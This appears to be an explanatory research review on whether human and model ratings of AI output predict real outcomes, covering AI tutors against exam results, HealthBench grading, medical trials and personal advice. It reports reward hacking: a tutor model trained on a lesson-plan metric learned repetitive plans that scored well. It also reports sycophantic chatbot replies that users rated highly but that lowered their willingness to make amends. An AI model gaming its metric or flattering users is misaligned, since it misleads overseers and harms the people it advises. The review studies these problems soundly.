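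AI can also shift people towards work that is worth doing but used to take too long. METR gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of the engineer's output is $\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$, so the engineer needs to produce both. Splitting the time equally is best in both cases. In an eight-hour day, the engineer then produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, or 4 of each with it.

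| What is compared | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One pull request, by hand and with AI | 5 ÷ 1 hours | 5.0 |
| The new day's work, by hand and with AI | 24 ÷ 8 hours | 3.0 |
| Value of the new day and the old day | 4 ÷ 1.79 | 2.2 |
| The old day's work, by hand and with AI | 8 ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 |

All four numbers are correct. A judge given only the sessions in which the engineer used AI would produce the first number, even though the engineer's output is worth only 2.2 times as much as before.

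*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the gain in value lies between the factor for the old work and the factor for the new work, provided that people divide their time optimally and that doubling every task doubles the value. It also shows that the factor for the new work can overstate the gain by any amount. The first condition is doubtful in practice because people choose tasks by how much they think AI helps. METR acknowledges that if people misjudge this, even the order of the two factors can reverse.

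The same problem affects forecasts for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that universal use of current AI over ten years would raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year. This assumes that the savings Claude estimated for the tasks in its chats apply to all work of the same type. METR objects that people choose which tasks they bring to Claude. Translating a paragraph may go five times faster, but a translator's other work needn't speed up nearly as much. The forecast also depends on how good Claude's work was, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic halved the forecast after analysing how often Claude fails.

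## Do judgements of good tutoring predict learning?

It is easier to check judgements of teaching against what students learned than to find out how long a piece of code would have taken to write by hand, because schools and universities already set exams. Researchers have compared human ratings of teaching with exam results for decades, and have found a weak relationship or none. With model judges of tutoring, they usually test only whether the models agree with people. In the closest thing so far to a direct test against learning, the models tended to give higher ratings to teachers whose pupils gained less.

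### Students' ratings of their teachers

Students can misjudge how much they learned in a class they have just taken. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. For one topic, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked through problems together, with help from the instructor. For the next topic, the groups swapped. Both versions used the same handouts. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test.

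Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher after the active class, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. But they felt that they had learned less, by about the same margin. The researchers think students take the ease of following a smooth lecture as a sign of learning, and struggling with a problem as a sign that they don't understand it. A judge trained on these students' ratings would learn to prefer clear explanations to questions that make students work out the answer.

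Universities collect a similar kind of rating at the end of most courses. To test whether students learn more from highly rated teachers, researchers use large courses split into sections that have different teachers but the same exam. They correlate each section's average rating of its teacher with its average exam score. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which defenders of student ratings cited for decades.

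*Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reanalysed this evidence and found that the high correlations came mainly from studies with very few sections. Larger studies found little or no correlation, as you would expect if small studies with weak correlations went unpublished. In the paper's updated analysis, ratings explained at most about 1% of the variation in learning (a correlation of about 0.1). In studies that adjusted for what students already knew, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

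Defenders of ratings reply that sections of the same course share a syllabus, which leaves teachers little room to differ, and that a common exam misses things like a lasting interest in the subject. These are reasonable arguments that ratings might be worth more than the correlation suggests, but they aren't evidence that ratings predict learning.

The answer can also depend on which exam researchers use. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) tracked students across courses at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in the current course, but higher ratings went with worse results in the follow-on courses. Perhaps some professors taught to the exam, which their students liked but which prepared them less well for later courses.

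### Trials of AI tutors

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. A teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised on problems, then took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had either a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT or a guarded tutor, which used the same model but was told to give hints rather than answers. The table compares each AI group with the textbook group.

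| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam without AI | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | That they had done no worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference | That they had done better |

Many students with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer. Besides instructions, the guarded tutor's prompt contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain chatbot often got the problems wrong. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference came from withholding answers.

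Both groups overestimated what AI had done for them compared with a textbook. But someone using their beliefs to choose between the two AI systems would have correctly picked the guarded tutor, as would someone using practice scores. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that ratings can be badly wrong about whether AI helps and still be useful for choosing between two tutors.

Students in a Harvard trial learned more with an AI tutor than in an active class. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had nearly 200 physics students learn one topic in an active class and another at home with an AI tutor. On tests straight afterwards, the median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class, and students typically spent less time. The comparison was demanding because active classes had beaten lectures in the 2019 experiment.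 Students also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so this time their feelings agreed with their test results.

Guardrails alone can't explain why the Harvard tutor raised learning and the Turkish one didn't, since both had worked solutions in their prompts and instructions not to give everything away. The Harvard tutor replaced a class and took students through new material in a planned order. The Turkish students used theirs only to practise what a teacher had just covered, and the textbook group practised too. The students in the two trials were also very different. Neither trial's main test measured how much students remembered weeks later.

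*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews other trials and finds similarly mixed results. In a five-month trial in high schools, students did better on a final exam taken without AI when a tutoring system adapted the order of practice problems to each student than when the order was fixed. Students found another system, Ruffle&Riley, more engaging than reading, so a judge trained on engagement would have preferred it, but the students didn't learn significantly more from it in the short term.

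Such trials are a small part of the research on AI tutors. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies by the strongest evidence each offered about learners. In the table, "transfer" means applying what one has learned to unfamiliar material.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A component or single response works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
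| Effects on a later task or on the conversation | 17 |
| Measured learning by real students | 9 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

Adak and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as failure rates, because someone who builds a simulated student, for example, may not claim to improve learning. But even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured what people learned. Most of the others relied on judgement, often a model's.

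### What tutoring rubrics reward

Most tutoring rubrics start from scaffolding, support that a teacher gives while a student needs it and withdraws as the student improves. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) finds that several benchmarks reduce scaffolding to roughly the same criteria, whether the chatbot responds to the student's particular difficulty and whether it asks guiding questions. The paper's judge reads the whole conversation up to the message it is scoring, because the same hint can be well timed in one conversation and useless in another.

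*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rubric with eight questions: did the tutor recognise the mistake, point to the right place, avoid giving away the answer, offer relevant guidance, make the next step clear, stay consistent with what the student had said, use an encouraging or neutral tone, and sound natural? The Turkish trial gives some support for the question about giving away the answer. The connection between sounding natural and learning is much less obvious.

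Developers validate judges that use such rubrics by comparing their scores with people's. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for maths tutoring, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.725 with experts' scores, which the paper presents as confirming that the method is valid. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.707 with experienced tutors' scores.

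*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports even better figures. Its four model judges had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74 to 0.91 with the human consensus, while pairs of human annotators had only 0.51 to 0.55 with each other. Part of this gap arises because the consensus is a majority vote of three people, which is less noisy than a single person's rating. None of these comparisons involved testing students.

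Niousha and colleagues studied what students did with feedback, using 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. An AI tutor commented on each submission that failed a test. The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025, both built on GPT-4. The newer one first looked for likely misconceptions from a list the instructors had written.

A model judge labelled each comment with the eight-part rubric. It also compared the comment with the student's next submission to estimate what share of the comment's sentences had influenced the code and how often the student had applied them correctly.

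Both tutors did so well on the rubric, with at least 87% of comments meeting each criterion, that it could hardly separate them. Students' behaviour differed more. The share of sentences that influenced the next submission was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with the newer tutor. (Different students took the course each year, so the tutor may not be the whole reason.)

But students can act on feedback without learning from it. When the newer tutor gave away the answer, students applied its advice correctly 79% of the time, compared with 53% when it didn't. Niousha and colleagues suspect that the students were copying. A judge that rewarded correct use of feedback would therefore push a tutor towards giving away answers, which hurt exam scores in Turkey.

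The study has no test of learning, so the researchers checked their measures against students' ratings of whether a comment was helpful. They conclude that engagement is more strongly associated with these ratings than teaching quality is. That is true of the individual measures, but the two sets predict the ratings about equally poorly. A common measure of fit, which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the average rating, was 0.0048 for the teaching quality rubric, 0.0047 for engagement and 0.0064 for both together. These figures also include the effect of the year in which the student took the course.

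### Measured help and later exams

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations and exam results from a university course on AI. Students could consult a chatbot for assignments but not in the three exams. A model sorted 14,637 of the chatbot's replies into five levels: no real help, prompting the student to think, hinting, explaining, and providing a complete solution.

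The researchers first predicted each exam score from the student's earlier marks and the kinds of messages the student had sent. They then added the average level of help the student had received as a predictor.

| Exam | Variation explained without level of help | With level of help |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| Second | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Third | 24.0% | 25.0% |

None of the three improvements was statistically significant. More direct help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third, with correlations of about 0.15, 0.13 and −0.11 after controlling for the other factors.

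This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter, because the level hardly varied. The chatbot had no instructions to teach, and over 95% of its replies were explanations or complete solutions. Only 43 of the 14,637 were hints. The model that sorted the replies also often mistook complete solutions for explanations, which makes the comparison between those two less reliable, and it was the only comparison with plenty of data. To find out whether hints work better than answers, researchers would need to assign students to tutors that differ in this way, as the Turkish trial did.

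### A tutor trained to score well

Developers also use rubrics to train tutors, and a score that looks sensible for ordinary lessons may be high for strange ones too. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tested this with their own metric of how well a tutor adapts its teaching to the student.

The tutor reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five choices, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give, with four options for each choice. The researchers drew up tables, based on well-known theories of learning, that give every option a value between −1 and +1 for each kind of learner. The plan's score is the average value of its 25 choices. No language model does the scoring, but many rubrics for model judges also average separate marks.

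The researchers first had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plan lessons for 2,000 invented learners. They then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 of these cases to give answers that scored as high as possible. Thirty-one graduate students with education degrees rated Gemini's plans for 38 learners. Several weeks later, they rated plans for the same learners without knowing that 30 of the plans now came from the trained model.

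| | Metric before | Metric after | Educators' rating before (of 5) | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 plans replaced | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 plans unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The trained model had learned to repeat itself. If $a_t$ stands for the choices in activity $t$, $c$ for the description of the learner, and $s$ for the value in the tables, the score is

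$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} s(a_t, c).$$

Keeping $c$ the same for all five activities amounts to assuming that the student never learns, hence the title. Whatever scores best for the first activity therefore also scores best for the other four. Suppose that close guidance is worth 0.6 for a beginner, occasional hints 0.4 and independent work 0.2. A plan that moves from guidance (two activities) to hints (two) to independent work (one) scores 0.44. Five activities with close guidance score 0.6, although by the fifth the student should no longer be a beginner.

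The trained model produced fully repetitive plans for every learner, including 200 it had not seen in training. For one of the five kinds of choice, the type of mental task, it gave all 200 the same option. Its score on that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the average, a measure of adaptation, still rose because of gains on the other four.

The metric was difficult to fix. The researchers rescored the plans, assuming that the learner progresses from one activity to the next. Repetition then usually stopped being the best strategy, but the trained model's plans still scored slightly higher than the originals.

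The fall in the educators' ratings is harder to interpret. Every choice in a plan came with a short description, and the trained model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions word for word from a stock of general phrases in its training data. The educators may have disliked these as much as the repetition. About a fifth to a quarter of their comments on the weakest part of the new plans mentioned the repetition, and the educators who mentioned it gave lower ratings. But they never rated plans from the untrained Qwen, so a difference between Qwen and Gemini could also have contributed, although the untrained Qwen scored almost the same as Gemini on the metric.

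Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can validly measure teaching and still be unsafe to train on. Their data support the warning about training better than the claim of validity. Even before training, the metric had no clear relationship with the educators' ratings (a correlation of −0.15), and the educators rated the 30 plans with the worst metric scores as highly as the 8 with the best. But they gave 90% of the plans a 4 or a 5, so their ratings could hardly have revealed a relationship even if there was one.

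No student used the plans, so the study compares one judgement of teaching with another. The educators are probably right that five near-identical activities make a poor lesson, but the Harvard students were also confident about which class had taught them more, and they were wrong. Some developers try to target learning more directly by training tutors on a prediction of whether the student will answer the next question correctly.

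### Model ratings and pupils' test gains

Only a few datasets record both what happened in a lesson and how much the pupils learned. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used one that covers about 350 American maths teachers of nine- to eleven-year-olds. Trained experts had watched videos of the lessons and rated them on standard scales. The dataset also includes value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils improved on tests over the year than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict.

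Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of parts of these lessons and asked for ratings on the same scales. They then compared lessons in pairs. If a model rates one lesson above another, did the first teacher's pupils also gain more? Leaving ties aside, their measure is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a completely reversed order.

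| What the rating covers | Experts and pupils' gains | Models and pupils' gains, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Managing behaviour | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Dialogue about the content | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Dealing with pupils' errors | 0.02 | −0.23 |

Averaged over all the ratings, the models' figure was −0.156 (interval −0.205 to −0.107), which means they put about 42% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The sizes of the figures in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because only the models' figures are adjusted for things like the class's earlier results and the timing of the lesson. But without those adjustments, the models were still below the experts on dealing with errors, at about −0.15 for a typical model.

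The models whose ratings were closest to the experts' were no better at predicting pupils' gains, and in many cases they were worse. Using versions of the models that reason before answering didn't help either. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts, and combining them made the predictions worse. When Hardy and Kim gave more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, the figure for dealing with errors fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. They suspect that the models respond to things like fluent language and lively participation, which have little to do with how much pupils learn.

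These results do not show that model judges will always prefer worse teaching, for several reasons. Each transcript covers a few minutes, while the value-added score covers a year. The models read text, while the experts saw the classroom. The adjustment also removes differences linked to teachers' knowledge of maths and of common misconceptions, which may help make a lesson good. Finally, human teachers gave these lessons to whole classes, so a judge might do better or worse on conversations between one student and an AI tutor.

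The judges were also fairly crude. Hardy and Kim took their prompts from a 2023 study, and *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) notes that that study's ratings of classroom dialogue had almost no correlation with experts' ratings (−0.05 to 0.07). A developer who checked for agreement would have rejected such a judge. The results therefore show how these models rate teaching without being fitted to expert ratings, and a judge trained on such ratings might avoid the reversal.

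A model judge that agreed with experts would still be copying people who predict learning poorly. Hardy and Kim cite earlier research in which experts' ratings, averaged to reduce noise, correlated with pupils' gains at only 0.09 on a maths-specific scale and 0.18 on a general one. MMTutorBench's judge correlates 0.725 with its experts. If those experts' ratings correlate 0.18 with learning, then given these two correlations, the judge's own correlation with learning could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.81.

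## Do highly rated medical answers and personal advice leave people better off?

There is little evidence that highly rated medical answers and personal advice leave people better off, and only some of the studies were large enough to find out. In one trial, members of the public who consulted a chatbot about a medical problem made no better decisions than people who looked for help in their usual way. In another, most people followed a chatbot's personal advice, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had talked to it about their hobbies. In a study in Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors when an AI system checked their work, but too few of their patients answered follow-up calls to tell whether patients recovered more often.

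Raters, on the other hand, have liked chatbots' medical answers since at least 2023.

### Answers that raters prefer to doctors'

Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that doctors had answered for strangers on a Reddit forum. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred ChatGPT's 79% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long as the doctors'.

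*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. But participants gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a doctor had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. Chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a doctor got the highest ratings.

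Raters also score newer models' answers well above those of doctors on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, more than 90% of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were positive on nine of ten qualities. For the doctors' replies, at least 45% of ratings were negative on nine of the ten.

Doctors' short replies to strangers on Reddit are probably not their best work, though. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with doctors on real-world counselling about medicines, and the doctors did better. The evaluators weren't told who wrote each answer, but they recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers, which were again much longer (a median of 186 words against 77).

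### HealthBench and its grader

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark that replaces overall preference with specific criteria. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for them, or about ten per conversation, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is

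$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria met}}{\text{total positive points available}}.$$

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, 5 for plain language and −8 for suggesting a harmful drug. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but also suggests the drug scores 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 out of a possible 20 points, or 35%.

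OpenAI validated the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on whether answers met particular criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on a measure that averages how well a grader recognises the criteria an answer meets and the criteria it doesn't. Physicians match one another about as well. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), this check covered 60,896 examples, and GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician on five of the benchmark's seven themes.

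Matching physicians is a modest standard here, because they often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians marked the same answers, and their scores differed by an average of 0.235, where a perfect answer gets 1. Model graders also differ in ways that are hard to correct for. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on 34 general criteria, so adding or subtracting a constant doesn't make their scores comparable.

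Scores have risen quickly, from 32% for GPT-4o to 60% for the later o3, according to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that by April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians' answers.

A harder version, HealthBench Professional, deliberately includes many conversations in which doctors tried to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models.

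A 15-point lead means the model's answers earned more of the available points. A doctor may lose points by leaving out something this particular patient doesn't need to hear, while a longer answer that includes it earns them. According to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, the standard HealthBench Professional score is adjusted for length, which should reduce the advantage of longer answers.

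OpenAI uses both benchmarks to measure what it calls progress in health, which *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* defines as giving responses that are accurate, understandable and grounded in good judgment. These are all properties of the response, but to benefit, a patient also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and act on it.

### The same models in the hands of the public

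*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

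| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

On both questions, people who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. A model working alone received the whole scenario, but people described it in their own words and often omitted details the model needed. The models also mentioned correct conditions that participants left out of their answers.

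This null result is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 325 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a gain of around 10 percentage points. The trial could have missed a smaller gain. It also used models that are now old, and newer ones might generate better questions. The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe it better.

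Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and neither their results nor the models' scores on medical exam questions predicted the failures of real participants. This matters because developers increasingly test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which cost little and put no one at risk.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) suggests one reason why simulations mislead. It compared model-generated patients with people who play patients for medical training. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well, but differed in conversational style and tended to express more negative emotion. A simulated patient may therefore volunteer every relevant symptom in a way that a worried or distracted person wouldn't. (Even the human standard in this comparison was a performance, and all the cases were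 respiratory.)

It is also unclear what a realistic simulation should resemble. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, notes that transcripts of talk therapy are a poor standard because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

Simulations can still find faults before real users do. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India that tell people how urgently they need care, and the developers fixed unsafe behaviour as a result. The same version of Claude played the users and graded the chatbots. *SIM-UT* recommends that developers keep monitoring live conversations, because real users vary more in language and literacy and have longer conversations than simulated ones. Simulations are much better at finding faults than at showing that real patients would manage.

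### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Researchers who study mental-health chatbots tend to assess either the responses or the patients, but rarely both, according to *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026). One large study of general medicine did both. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In January 2025, it randomly gave half the clinicians at 15 clinics AI Consult, a system that used GPT-4o to check a patient's record while the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concerns, a yellow one offered optional advice, and a red one brought up a warning the clinician had to acknowledge.

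Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 and o3 the physicians' instructions and had them rate the records. (OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | According to GPT-4.1 | According to o3 |
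|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

Both judges, GPT-4.1 and o3, agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. On whether a record showed an error in history-taking, the chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between two physicians. But GPT-4.1's estimate of the reduction in treatment errors was clearly larger than the physicians' estimate, with an interval of 19% to 24% compared with 7% to 18%.

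Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. One OpenAI model checked the notes of clinicians with AI Consult as they wrote them, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes. By the end of the study, their notes were also longer, at about 600 characters against 490. But the models' larger estimates could also be more accurate than the physicians' if their ratings were less noisy, because rater noise can make the difference between two groups look smaller than it is.

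The physicians, too, saw only the notes, so part of the 32% reduction in history-taking errors may come from clinicians writing down questions they would have asked anyway.

The effect on patients is much less certain. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and about 40% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Going by the published intervals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 percentage points lower with AI Consult to 0.3 points higher. A 1.3-point drop would be a 30% relative reduction in patients who hadn't improved, larger than the reduction in diagnostic or treatment errors.

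This null result comes from a study with too little statistical power, as Korom and colleagues acknowledge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference, a study would need around 24,000 answered calls in each group, roughly five times as many as this one had. Over 95% of patients felt better within eight days in any case. Asking patients how they feel also reveals little about, say, an unnecessary antibiotic or a chronic illness that the clinician caught early.

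All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Another 21 didn't answer. Clinicians with AI Consult also had longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

Good advice alone wasn't enough to change what clinicians did. In the first month, Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound, but clinicians who saw them left almost as many problems unresolved as clinicians who couldn't. Treatment errors fell by only about 4% that month, and the interval included zero. Penda then made the system faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. A judge that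 read only the warnings would have scored them well from the start but couldn't have predicted when they would begin to help.

### Satisfied patients

In one of their smaller findings, Korom and colleagues report that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere when a physician judged that a clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the study, so it may not hold up, but they suggest that patients judge care partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need. If so, a developer who treated returning patients as a sign of good care would be rewarding inappropriate prescriptions.

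Health researchers studied whether highly rated care leaves patients better off long before chatbots existed. Fenton and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed more than 50,000 American adults who had rated their doctors. According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, the most satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department over the next year, but they were more likely to be admitted to hospital and spent more on healthcare. Their death rate was also about 26% higher than that of the least satisfied quarter.

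Fenton and colleagues didn't assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied, so their study doesn't establish that doctors please patients by giving them harmful treatments. Someone with a serious illness sees doctors more often and may come to value them more, without the satisfaction doing any harm. The researchers adjusted for how healthy people said they were, but that can't capture every difference between patients.

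Other data complicate this objection. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* analysed 10,157 people from a later round of the same national survey and found that healthier people were more satisfied, so illness doesn't simply make people happier with their doctors. But people with higher medical spending were also more satisfied, and among people who report the same health, those who spend more may be sicker in ways the survey misses. The link between satisfaction and death is therefore a good reason not to use satisfaction as a stand-in for health, but it is weak evidence that satisfying patients increases their risk of death.

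Higher patient ratings sometimes go with better outcomes. *Elements of patient satisfaction* describes research linking greater satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a study of major surgery in which patients at highly rated hospitals cost Medicare, the US public insurer, $2,698 less over 30 days. Much of the saving came from lower spending on care after discharge and from fewer readmissions.

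These cases may differ from Fenton's because patients were rating different things. Patients know whether anyone explained how to look after a wound, and clear instructions plausibly keep people out of hospital. Patients have a much harder time knowing whether a prescription was necessary. The surgical study also compared hospitals, and averaging many patients' ratings removes much of the variation due to individual temperament.

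### Following advice and feeling no better

People also ask chatbots about careers and relationships, where no test or diagnosis can settle whether the advice was right. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Each person had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of the nine groups, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

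The advice was safe by professional standards. The researchers trained a judge on responses that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had graded, and used it to block harmful messages before participants saw them. When they checked the blocked messages by hand, 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful.

Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. More than 60% said they had followed it even when it concerned something consequential or hard to reverse. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

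Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining several standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

This null result is much more informative than Penda's. If one point on the score is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, the interval rules out an average advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations over a chat about hobbies, which is tiny. The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because everyone talked to one. A general score may also be too broad to detect the benefit of useful advice about, for example, a job application. The trial tested one short conversation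 in the general population, so the result doesn't apply to people in crisis or to months of daily use.

The advice would have looked more helpful if judged by asking people whether it had helped. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings about one point higher than people who hadn't. They also reported larger gains in well-being. But both differences were at least as large in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on any suggestion does people good, or people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better. Either way, satisfied users' ratings couldn't show that advice about their problems helped more than small talk.

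In one comparison within the trial, the version of the advice that people responded to better also had the better outcome. In half of the eight advice groups, GPT-4o had information about the participant, such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem. People followed this personalised advice slightly more often than the general advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and those who followed it said it made them feel slightly better than followers of the general advice did. Their well-being at the follow-up was also higher, by 0.05. However, even the personalised advice did no better than the hobby conversations.

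### Advice that takes the user's side

Users may respond less sensibly to advice about a quarrel. In the UK trial, an exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such sycophancy directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

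In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is to blame. The researchers chose disputes in which the voters had blamed the person telling the story but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. The table shows how a sycophantic reply changed their answers on scales from 1 to 7.

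| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, with AI or human named as adviser (801) | Real dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

These effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A judge trained on their quality ratings would learn to give higher scores to replies that made people less willing to apologise, which would add to the sycophancy researchers have already found in preference data.

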